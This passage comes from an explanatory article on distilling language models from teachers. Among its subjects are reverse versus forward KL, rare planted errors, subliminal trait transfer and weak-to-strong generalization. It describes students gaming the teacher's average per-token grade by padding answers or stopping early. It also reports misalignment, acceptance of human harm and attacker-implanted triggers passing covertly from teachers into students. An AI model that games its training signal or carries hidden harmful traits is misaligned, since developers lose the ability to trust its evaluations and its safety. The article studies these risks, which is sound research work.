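With the clean expert, cloning learned fastest, and only the standard forward-KL version failed. With the noisy expert, both greedy versions reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and both standard versions had learned nothing after a million expert runs. Training on the student's own attempts was therefore not enough by itself. The noisy expert's answers became random after any wrong total, including one the student had written, so a student that sampled at random soon got useless feedback. Sriraman and colleagues deliberately chose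 this pessimistic kind of noise, and much of the disadvantage of sampling comes from that choice.

Their second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. To add noise, the researchers raised the teacher's sampling temperature, which made it choose more evenly among possible tokens. The teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems at temperature 1. At temperature 4, it often produced strings of random characters and solved none of the problems.

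With the temperature-1 teacher, all the on-policy methods clearly beat cloning, and the forward-KL versions reached about 40%. With the temperature-4 teacher, cloning and standard on-policy distillation reduced the student's score from 9.09% to 0%, while the greedy reverse-KL version raised it. The paper is inconsistent about the greedy forward-KL version, which the appendix includes among the methods that worked but the main text does not.

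Raising the temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities but keeps their order, so the most probable token stays the same for any given text. The noise in both experiments therefore behaved like random slips. Neither experiment tested whether the student would copy a consistent error planted in the teacher.

### Grading a solution that is already wrong

Suppose a student writes that 3 × 7 = 24. The teacher should give the wrong number a low grade, but it grades each later token as a continuation of the text containing the error. Later tokens consistent with 24 may therefore get good grades, and a long solution has many of them. *Correcting or Continuing?* examines what happens when most of the training text follows mistakes like this.

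In its main experiment, a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a frozen 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student trained on 904 problems that it solved at most three-quarters of the time, and was tested on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy fell in all five matched configurations, even as the student's KL divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. Accuracy also fell in all three configurations from a separate codebase. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability that all eight would go in the same direction, up or down, would be 0.0078.

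The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. One of the three added configurations learned from rewards without a teacher, and another imitated reference solutions, so neither tested on-policy distillation. The five matched configurations alone give p = 0.063. The test set is also small, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the untrained student's score varied between 40% and 46.7%. Three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20 and 0 points.

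The student did have room to improve. In a separate check on 116 problems that it didn't always solve, showing it the worked solution raised its accuracy by 26.9 points. The same training code raised a smaller student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, but that comparison changed the student, the teacher and the difficulty of the problems. Mistaken beginnings are a plausible cause of the decline on AIME, but the experiments don't isolate their effect.

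### Two ceilings in small students

A student that learns only from grades on its own text gets no grade for a method it never tries. DAgger avoids this because the expert names the right action even if the student would never have chosen it. *Solving Without Stopping* measures how much small students can learn from grades alone. It distils an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into students of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, using three training routes and three mathematics benchmarks.

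In all 27 combinations, the distilled student's single-attempt accuracy stayed below the share of problems it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before training. At most an eighth of the gain came from problems it had never solved in those attempts. The teacher's accuracy was also an upper limit, and smaller students stayed further below it.

Training can raise the ceiling set by the student's earlier attempts. Solving a problem at least once in 48 attempts is easier than solving it in a single attempt, so it is unsurprising for single-attempt accuracy to fall short of that ceiling. On AIME 2026, the share of problems that the 4-billion-parameter student solved at least once in 48 attempts rose from 40% to 70% on one route that used long reasoning. But Wang and colleagues found that distillation helped most when the student had few attempts, and that the untrained model largely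 caught up when they allowed up to 1,024 attempts.

Students that reasoned at length before answering also stopped finishing their reasoning. The table shows the students that first trained on short solutions from outside sources.

| Student | Share of teacher's accuracy after distillation | Stops that came with a right answer, early in training | Responses that stopped, steps 1–5 | Responses that stopped, steps 6–10 |
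|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 76% | 52% | 62% | 21% |
| 1.7B | 46% | 13% | 45% | 13% |
| 0.6B | 34% | 4% | 58% | 11% |

Where a student ended its reasoning, the teacher usually also gave a high probability to stopping. But in a typical response that ran to the length limit, the teacher's probability of stopping never rose above about one in ten million. The teacher fails to favor stopping in these responses, although it rarely fails to stop in its own solutions. Training preserved mainly the stops that came with right answers, and the smallest student started with few of those.

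### When a stronger teacher gives worse guidance

Wang and colleagues trained the same student, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, with each of four teachers. Two were ordinary Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the other two were versions of these trained further with reinforcement learning. The 4-billion version with the extra training was the best of the four at solving problems but produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The 1.7-billion version with the extra training produced the best student.

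To explain this, Wang and colleagues measured whether the teacher's grades separate right attempts from wrong ones:

informativeness = average grade per token in right attempts − average grade per token in wrong attempts

For example, if right attempts have an average grade of −0.3 and wrong ones −0.2, informativeness is −0.1, and wrong attempts get higher grades on average. The strongest teacher's informativeness stayed negative throughout training. The best teacher's started negative and rose above zero. Informativeness stayed near zero for the two ordinary models, and their students improved quickly on easier problems before levelling off.

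This correlation comes from only four teachers and one student, so it doesn't prove a cause. Still, it gives developers a way to check a teacher on the student's own attempts, which the teacher's test scores can't replace. The check needs verified answers, which the teacher doesn't supply.

The average grade can also rise when the reasoning hasn't improved. If 100 tokens of bad reasoning have grades that add up to −20, their average is −0.2. Adding 900 filler tokens, each with a grade of zero, raises the average to −0.02. Wang and colleagues saw students pad their answers to the length limit, and also saw students write a safe opening sentence and stop. In both cases the average grade rose as accuracy fell, and limiting extreme grades prevented both behaviors.

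### Letting the expert take over midway

Software agents are language models that fix bugs by reading files, editing code and running tests over dozens of steps. Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* why DAgger suits these agents badly. The expert supplies one action at a time and never finishes a run, so it produces no completed repair to test. It must also reprocess the history for each action, which takes a lot of compute.

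In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) have the student begin each run and hand over to the expert at a random point within the first 30 steps. The expert receives the full history and finishes the task. In one run, the student spent 29 steps failing to find the bug before the expert took over, found it and fixed it. The researchers discard runs that fail the software's tests and train the student only on the expert's part of the remaining runs.

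Their larger student had 32 billion parameters, and its expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the share of problems the student solved on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, after different kinds of training.

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| none | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
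| with takeovers, but also training on the student's part | 31.8% |
| with takeovers, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Training on the student's own steps eliminated nearly all the gain, even though every run had passed the tests. For a student with 7 billion parameters, training on those steps made no difference. Later takeovers seemed to help slightly, with 31% of problems solved after takeovers in steps 0–6 and 32.6% after those in steps 16–30, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

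DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over, because after the switch the run follows the expert's choices instead of the student's. The software tests do provide an independent check on the finished repair, but they don't check every step leading to it. Some agents fixed the bug despite reading the same files over and over, so Lauffer and colleagues had to remove repetitive runs separately. If the expert never fixes a certain kind of bug, all its attempts fail the tests, and the student gets no examples of how to fix it.

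## Which rare errors and hidden traits distillation passes on

The noisy teachers in the last section made only random errors. In ErrOPD, Li and colleagues planted a consistent error of known frequency in the teacher and tested whether the student copied it.

The main task was to score eight items, such as products from a shopping search, and return the scores as a list in JSON, a common data format. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each teacher on lists that stopped after the seventh item with a probability of 0.2. The teachers then left out the last item in 19 to 22% of their answers, but the students did so at most once in 808 answers. The error resembles "faulty" in the four-action example because the teacher's probability of closing the list early stays near 0.2 from list to list.

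Each student then trained on its own lists for 42 steps, with 128 prompts per step. The teacher scored the student's tokens under reverse KL and supplied its own next token at each position under forward KL. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points the student's error rate rose.

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | 19.4% | +13.4 | under 0.05 |
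| Llama 3, 3B and 8B | 21.8% | +19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B and 9B | 22.0% | +19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B and 9B | 22.0% | +16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B and 9B | 22.0% | +14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | 20.8% | +23.4 | 0 |

Forward KL passed on the error in every run, while reverse KL barely changed the students' error rates. The same difference appeared when the teacher repeated an item's ID or asked a database for two results instead of one, and with teachers that closed 2% to 78% of their lists early. With the 78% teacher, forward KL raised the student's error rate by 62.8 points, while the reverse-KL students still made no errors in the test.

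A student may also copy only the beginning of an error. One teacher sometimes replaced an ID with a made-up string of ten tokens. After forward-KL training, the student wrote an invalid ID in 12.3% of its answers, but never the teacher's string. A single token is enough to depart from the real IDs, and the student could learn the remaining tokens only after writing that first one in its own text, so it had little practice with them.

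### Why a rare action moves slowly under reverse KL

A student that can match the teacher exactly would eventually learn to copy the early closes under either divergence, so mode-seeking doesn't explain this result. Li and colleagues argue that the two objectives differ in how fast the student reaches that match.

A language model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. After the seventh item, we can treat the model as choosing between two tokens, one that closes the list and one that continues it. Let p be the student's probability of closing, q the teacher's, and η the learning rate. The student's score for closing minus its score for continuing is the log-odds of closing, logit p = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

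Under reverse KL, closing gets the grade ln(q/p) and continuing gets ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ). The first minus the second equals logit q − logit p. A grade counts only when the student writes the token, and it closes the list with probability p. Averaged over the student's choices, the score for closing rises by ηp(1 − p)(logit q − logit p), and the score for continuing falls by the same amount. Therefore,

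change in log-odds under reverse KL = 2ηp(1 − p)(logit q − logit p).

Under forward KL, the teacher picks the token, so it picks closing with probability q however rarely the student does. The score for closing rises by η(q − p) and the score for continuing falls by as much, which gives

change in log-odds under forward KL = 2η(q − p).

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the difference between the logits is 5.88. The reverse-KL change is then 2 × 0.0007 × 5.88, or about 0.008 times the learning rate, and the forward-KL change is about 0.4 times the learning rate, nearly fifty times as large. The gap narrows as the student makes the error more often:

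| Student's probability of the error | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.38 |
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The 0.0007 is one early close in 1,424 answers. In a much larger sample, the same student's rate was 0.011%, which would reduce the reverse-KL figure to 0.0017.

Neither formula depends on whether the action is right. Under reverse KL, the student should therefore also be slow to learn a good action that it almost never takes, although Li and colleagues tested only errors.

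### Changing the gradient at one decision

To test whether the students wrote too few early closes for the teacher to grade, Li and colleagues used a version of reverse KL that computes the gradient for every token in the vocabulary, whether or not the student wrote it. This removes the randomness of sampling but keeps the factor p. After 42 steps, the Qwen3 students closed 2 of 4,000 lists early and the Llama students closed none of 2,424 early.

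Larger training steps didn't close the gap either. At ten times the learning rate, reverse KL changed the Qwen3 student's parameters slightly more per step than forward KL did, but it raised the error rate by 0.1 points, compared with 22.9 points for forward KL.

The researchers then changed only the size of the gradient at the end of the seventh item. They kept its direction and left every other position unchanged. The table shows the students' error rates after 42 steps.

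| Training | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| reverse KL | 0.05% | 0% |
| reverse KL, with forward KL's gradient size at the one decision | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| forward KL | 17.1% | 20.5% |
| forward KL, with reverse KL's gradient size at the one decision | 8.8% | 0% |

In both model families, a larger gradient at this one decision was enough to pass on the error. Without it, forward KL didn't pass on the error in Llama but still passed on about half as much in Qwen3, so training at other positions must have influenced Qwen3's decision too.

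Reverse KL protects against rare errors by only a small margin. Tripling the reverse KL gradient at the one decision brought the Qwen3 error rate to 7.2%. A loss of 95% reverse KL and 5% forward KL raised the error rate by 9.6 points, so developers who add a little forward KL for other reasons may pass rare errors on to the learner.

### What the formula gets wrong

Li and colleagues rely on the formula only for the direction of the change and its end point. After they fitted one constant, the formula predicted that reverse KL would raise the error rate by 18.9 points for a student that started at 1.3%, and by 16.9 points for one that started at 3.8%. The actual rises were 19.8 and 16.5 points.

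The formula predicted the wrong speeds. For the student that almost never made the error, it predicted a rise of 1.7 points in 42 steps, but there was none. At ten times the learning rate, it predicted a rise of 9.3 points, but the actual rise was 0.1. It also implied that no such student would acquire the error within 210 steps, but some did.

The formula treats each decision as having its own adjustable scores. In a neural network, all decisions share the same parameters, so training on the rest of the list can raise or lower the probability of closing it early by more than the tiny direct effect. The optimiser also rescales each parameter's step. On held-out lists, the change in the log-odds was almost unrelated to the student's starting probability of the error, whereas under the formula it would be nearly proportional to that probability.

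### A delay, and how errors get around it

Three of eight Qwen3 students acquired the error over 210 steps of reverse KL distillation and ended up making it in 17 to 20% of answers, close to their teacher's rate. The other five made it at most once in 800 answers. On the same task, two of eight Olmo students and one of 24 Llama students reached roughly the teacher's rate. If a student doesn't make the error after a short run, that is therefore only weak evidence that it won't after a longer one.

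The delay is much shorter for a student that already makes the error occasionally. Qwen3 students that started with an error rate of 0.11% gained 11.7 points within 42 steps, while those that started at 0.05% gained only 1 point. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student, the change from slow to fast gains came at a starting rate between 0.09% and 0.33%. A check of 100 answers would miss an error with a rate of 0.1% about nine times in ten.

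A student can also pick up a teacher's rare error while learning a frequent decision from it. Li and colleagues prepared a student that often wrote too many items but never too few. Under reverse KL, the faulty teacher corrected the student's overlong lists but also raised its rate of early closes by 9 points. A teacher without the planted error corrected the overlong lists just as well and passed on almost no early closes.

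Extrapolation, which pushes a student past its teacher, amplifies an error that the student has begun to pick up. With an extrapolation factor of 1.4, the error rate of the student that started at 1.3% rose by 48.1 points instead of 19.8, so it made the error more than twice as often as its teacher. The rate for the student with the overlong lists rose by 94.6 points instead of 9. Errors that students had not begun to pick up stayed rare at this factor, except in one run.

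Developers can miss all of this damage if they test with greedy decoding. A student that closes the list early with probability 0.2 still assigns a higher probability to continuing, so its greedy output is correct. Qwen3 students trained with forward KL produced valid lists 99.7% of the time under greedy decoding but left out an item in 13.4% of sampled answers. In the Llama and Olmo families, greedy decoding revealed some of the damage.

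Reverse KL could avoid the error without producing a worse student. Li and colleagues compared checkpoints, versions of a student saved at different points in training. For each of 21 forward-KL checkpoints that carried an error, they found a reverse-KL checkpoint with similar or better quality and an error rate at least 5 points lower.

These results come from planted errors that depend on a single token, and they may not extend to a teacher's natural habits. In a run on mathematics problems with about 57 times the training budget, reverse KL passed on many phrases that never appeared in 1,024 of the student's answers before training. For half of these phrases, the student closed at least 97% of the gap between its frequency and the teacher's.

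### Traits hidden in number sequences

In the case of the overlong lists, the error and the decision that carried it were closely related. Subliminal learning is a more surprising form of transfer, in which a student picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the basic experiment:

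1. Instruct a language model to love cats. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Train the student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student may then name cats much more often than before, although it has trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with the commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights are public. More worryingly, they also found that students became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful or untruthful answers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarises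 this result.

Traits transferred mainly when the teacher and the student were the same model, such as GPT-4.1 teaching GPT-4.1. According to Nature Asia, the researchers caution that the mechanism is unclear and that traits such as a favourite animal are simple.

### Why a shared starting model matters

A calculation for one small training step suggests why the starting model matters. Suppose that the teacher and the student begin with the same parameters, and the teacher moves by a small step Δᴛ, for example towards liking owls. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔᴛ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each parameter. The student now takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. With learning rate η, its parameters move by

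Δs = η · Jᵀ J Δᴛ,

and therefore

Δs · Δᴛ = η · ‖J Δᴛ‖² ≥ 0.

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher took a gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation, whatever the input.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student each have two parameters, u and v, which start at 0. Each model's preference for owls is u, and its output on number prompts is u + v. Training the teacher raises its u by 0.1, which raises both its preference for owls and its number output by the same amount. The student is then trained to match only the teacher's number output. With a learning rate of 0.5, one gradient step raises the student's u and v by 0.05 each. Its number output now matches the teacher's, and its preference for owls has risen by 0.05 without any data about owls.

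Now suppose the student is a different model, whose number output is v − u. A gradient step toward the same output raises v by 0.05 and lowers u by 0.05, which weakens its preference for owls. Without a shared starting model, the trait can strengthen, weaken or stay the same.

The guarantee covers only the direction of a single step. It doesn't establish how strong a trait will be after thousands of steps, or whether the student will show it in ordinary use.

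### How fragile the number-sequence effect is

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. LoRA's rank setting limits how complex this addition can be.

In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate was 9.1% at LoRA rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Preferences for other animals peaked at other ranks, and some never transferred. The effect disappeared when all the weights were trained instead of using LoRA.

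The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's question. The 50.4% rate came from students trained and tested with the same system prompt. When the test prompt named ChatGPT instead of Qwen, the rate fell to 19.9%, and with an empty prompt it fell to 12.9%. Turning off the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Their experiments support this for the open models they tested. But the effect was most consistent in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them.

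Other work traces the effect to a small share of the tokens. Schrodi and colleagues identified "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), training on these tokens alone preserves the transfer, and leaving them out weakens it.

Removing a few such tokens doesn't make a large dataset safe, though. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that leaving out the first token in each example where the teacher differed from the untrained student weakened the trait at every dataset size. But like a blind spot, the trait still grew stronger with more data, rising from 1.1 to 7.1 on the study's scale as the dataset grew from 10,000 to 60,000 examples.

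### Misaligned teachers and harmless prompts

Askin and colleagues studied a tendency to give harmful or untruthful answers, which has more practical consequences than a favourite animal. They divided prompts into twelve groups by topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), and trained a teacher for each group to answer its prompts this way. The students started from the same aligned model as the teachers, and all trained on 240 harmless prompts from a broad range of topics.

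The researchers compared three ways of training the student. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learned from the text of the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, it learned the teacher's full probability distribution at every token of those answers, using forward KL. For both methods, another model first removed answers that seemed misaligned. The third method was on-policy distillation with reverse KL. The table shows the average share of answers that were coherent but misaligned.

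| Model | Teacher | Supervised fine-tuning | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |

On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than supervised fine-tuning did, although the student never trained on text the teacher wrote. This seems to conflict with ErrOPD, where reverse KL passed on almost nothing. Li and colleagues suggest that a broad trait can be passed on through decisions the student makes often, as the early close was in the overlong lists.

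The starting rates also differ. In one set of tests, Askin and colleagues' Llama model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time before this training, far above the starting rates of 0.1 to 0.3% at which reverse KL quickly passed on list errors. But reinforcing misaligned answers that the student already gave can't be the only way the teacher passed on misalignment, because just as much came through when the researchers removed such answers from the student's text during training.

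Askin and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and changed the prompts or the source of the answers, to separate the teacher's influence from that of the text. After on-policy distillation, Llama students gave misaligned answers 67.2% of the time when trained on the general prompts and 24.5% when trained on mathematics problems. These figures are averages over four of the teachers and a narrower set of test prompts. Even after off-policy distillation on the benchmark's own correct solutions, the students gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, because the misaligned teacher still supplied the probabilities for each token.

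In another test, a student trained on answers written by a model misaligned on sports summaries, with probabilities supplied by a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring. The student gave misaligned answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring prompts, compared with 5% when the two models swapped roles. So the text affected how much misalignment passed to the student, but the teacher's probabilities mostly determined on which task it appeared.

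Distillation can pass on good behaviour in the same way. When misaligned students trained with an aligned teacher, all three methods brought them close to the original model's level.

### Correct answers from a different kind of model

In these experiments, the student and the teacher shared a starting model. Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that a trait can also pass between different models through correct answers to ordinary questions.

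Tang and Yen trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of human harm to reach a goal, and another to avoid it. Both versions answered science and technology questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers and used the same questions for every teacher. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, the last two from developers other than Qwen's. In the test, each student played a manager who had to choose between an objective and an option that avoided harm to people.

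Students of the harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option more often, at 58.7% versus 31.0% for Qwen2.5 and 51.5% versus 28.1% for Granite. On-policy distillation produced smaller differences in the same direction, of 7.4 and 9.1 percentage points. The one-step calculation requires a shared starting model, so it neither predicts this transfer nor rules it out. Models that have learned from similar text may have formed similar associations.

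The result varied with the pair of models. The differences were smaller when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral teachers, and Granite students showed little effect. The teachers also had no consistent effect on another safety behaviour, whether students refused harmful requests.

The two Qwen3 teachers would have chosen different tokens at about 2% of the positions in their answers. Many of these positions held ordinary words such as "how" or "rather", and the teachers differed on only some occurrences of those words. Leaving these positions out of training reduced the gap in harm avoidance from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite, and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen2.5. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't consistently reduce the gap.

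Checking the answers did not remove the harm-accepting trait, because verifying a chemistry answer tests the chemistry but not how the teacher weighs human safety. Tang and Yen then trained the students to prefer safer answers. This made them more cautious, but a student of the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than a student of the unmodified one. Some triggers that an attacker implants in a teacher also survive distillation.

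## When a learner trained on faulty labels beats their source

A learner can also make fewer errors than its reference without a reward or a verified answer. The simplest way is to copy the reference and then always take the most likely action. In the four-action example, this raises the average reward from 0.31 to 0.50, but if the faulty action were the most likely one, it would lower the average reward to 0.

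In language models, developers can take this step gradually by lowering the sampling temperature. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a copy of the reference plays usual 70% of the time and earns 0.35. At 0.1, it plays usual 99% of the time and earns 0.49. At a low temperature the copy almost never plays rare, but no temperature makes it play absent.

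Like NAILGUN with a noisy expert's corrections, this method removes slips, but it removes a blind spot only if the faulty action is in the minority.

### Many sources with different errors

If the data come from several experts, taking the most likely action amounts to letting them vote. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that a model transcends the experts who supplied its data when it earns more reward than the best of them. They prove that a model can't do this by sampling from an exact copy of the experts' combined behaviour if each expert is equally likely to answer any question. The copy earns the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the highest.

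Suppose three experts answer multiple-choice questions with four options. Each knows a different third of the subject and guesses at random elsewhere, so each scores 50%. On any question, one expert always picks the right option and the other two each pick it a quarter of the time. The right option therefore has a probability of 0.5 in the combined data, and each wrong one has about 0.17. A learner that samples from these probabilities also scores 50%, but one that picks the most likely answer scores 100%.

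Suppose the two experts who don't know the answer always share a misconception and choose the same wrong option. Each expert scores 33%. That wrong option has a probability of 0.67 on every question, so a learner that picks the most likely answer scores 0%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small language models on the text of online games, without giving them the board position or the rules. Each model's training games came only from players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model limited to players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

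Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This would make sense if weak players usually choose reasonable moves and blunder at different moments.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, the players' moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. The comparison covers only three datasets, and varied moves don't guarantee independent errors, since players could choose different good moves and still fall for the same trap.

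Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, made the errors independent by design. They invented a world of fictional facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew about 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. About a fifth of the experts therefore agreed on each right answer, while the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on what these experts wrote. It answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own when it sampled at a temperature of 1.

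Real non-experts often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge. A learner can still beat every expert if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about medicine, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test split equally between the two fields, each scores 50%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a learner that simply samples from that text scores 80%. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here because the two experts are no longer equally likely to answer each question.

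Abreu and colleagues also consider learners that combine knowledge from different experts. One expert may know who wrote a book and another where that author was born. A learner that has picked up both facts could name the birthplace of the book's author, which neither expert could do. Voting and specialisation can only select among answers that at least one expert would have given.

### Estimating who is expert where

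Demonstrators often differ in skill, and nobody may have recorded how good each one is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, infer this from the recordings. Their method, ILEED, needs to know only who made each recording. It assumes that demonstrator i, in situation s, chooses among A possible actions according to

πᵢ(a | s) = ρ · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / A,

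where π* is the best policy and ρ is the demonstrator's expertise in that situation, from 0 to 1. An expertise of 1 means acting exactly like the best policy, and 0 means acting at random. Training looks for the policy and the expertise levels that together make the recordings most probable. If one person's actions in a situation look random and another's are consistent, the method gives the first person a low ρ there and learns mainly from the second.

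In one test, an agent had to unlock a door, get past a strip of lava and reach a green square. Each of three simulated demonstrators was an expert at one of these tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. The learner's average reward was 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. The advantage disappeared when the demonstrators were better outside their speciality, following the expert policy half the time. The learner then earned 0.86 and the best demonstrator 0.90.

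ILEED can detect an error only if it looks like random noise. A demonstrator who sometimes acted at random would sometimes play absent, but the four-action reference never does. Given recordings of this reference alone, ILEED would therefore estimate an expertise close to 1 and treat the 0.39 probability of faulty as part of the best policy. Adding more demonstrators with the same blind spot wouldn't change this.

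### A weak supervisor and a strong student

A single frozen reference offers no other experts to vote with. But a learner that has already acquired a lot of knowledge elsewhere might use it to correct the reference's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They wanted an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, so they had small language models supervise large ones:

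1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They summarise the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

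If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

The students consistently did better than their supervisors. On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Students recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, and no method worked consistently in all settings.

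Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the student without ground-truth labels, but they checked their methods against those labels many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. For tasks that nobody can check, developers would have to choose a method without this help.

The PGR is also an average over all kinds of cases, so a student with a PGR of 0.5 might have corrected half of every type of error, or corrected all the scattered errors and copied a blind spot in full.

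Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may be too easy. The large models were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which included examples of people doing these tasks well. A system that surpasses people won't have such examples for tasks that only it can do. It may also predict human supervisors' answers very well, which would make their errors easier to copy than a small model's.

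Researchers have since tested the effect on other language and image tasks and tried to strengthen it, for example by using several weak supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and a growing number of theories. By 2026, researchers could use these theories to determine precisely when a student beats its supervisor in simplified settings such as linear regression, but not to predict how much a particular language model will gain.

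### Correcting labels from similar cases

One explanation is that correct labels on similar examples outweigh a wrong one. If a learner represents five examples in nearly the same way, it will tend to give them the same answer. To copy a wrong label on just one, it would have to learn something that sets that example apart.

Suppose that each label is either yes or no, and that the supervisor gets 20% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority of five labels is wrong with probability

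10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058.

If five labels are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, following the majority cuts the error rate to 5.8%. If the labels are always right or wrong together, the error rate stays at 20%.

Most references probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a reference has a blind spot covering 10% of cases, where every label is wrong, and makes independent errors on 11.1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is again 20%. A majority vote over five neighbours is wrong in 11% of cases, nearly all in the blind spot. With more neighbours, the error rate approaches 10% but can't go below it.

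Taking the majority label can also increase the error rate. In a region where the supervisor gets 60% of labels wrong, the majority of five independent labels is wrong 68% of the time.

The student can also extend its supervisor's labels to cases the supervisor doesn't cover. For example, a simple program might label film reviews by looking for words such as "great" and "boring", and skip reviews that contain neither. A student that already understands English may learn from these labels that the task is to recognise praise, and then label the skipped reviews too. Lang and colleagues (2024) studied both this effect and the correction of mistakes, according to *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026).

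To go beyond its supervisor in this way, a student needs examples that connect what the supervisor can recognise with what it can't. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) models such examples with easy and hard signals, which might be a dog's face and its tail. The supervisor can't use the hard signal at all, so it is right only half the time on images that show only that signal. But it correctly labels most images that show both, and a stronger student can learn from these that tails also indicate dogs. If 10% of images showed only a tail, the supervisor would mislabel about half of them, or 5% of all images, and the student could correct those errors without seeing the correct labels.

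### Stopping before the student learns the errors

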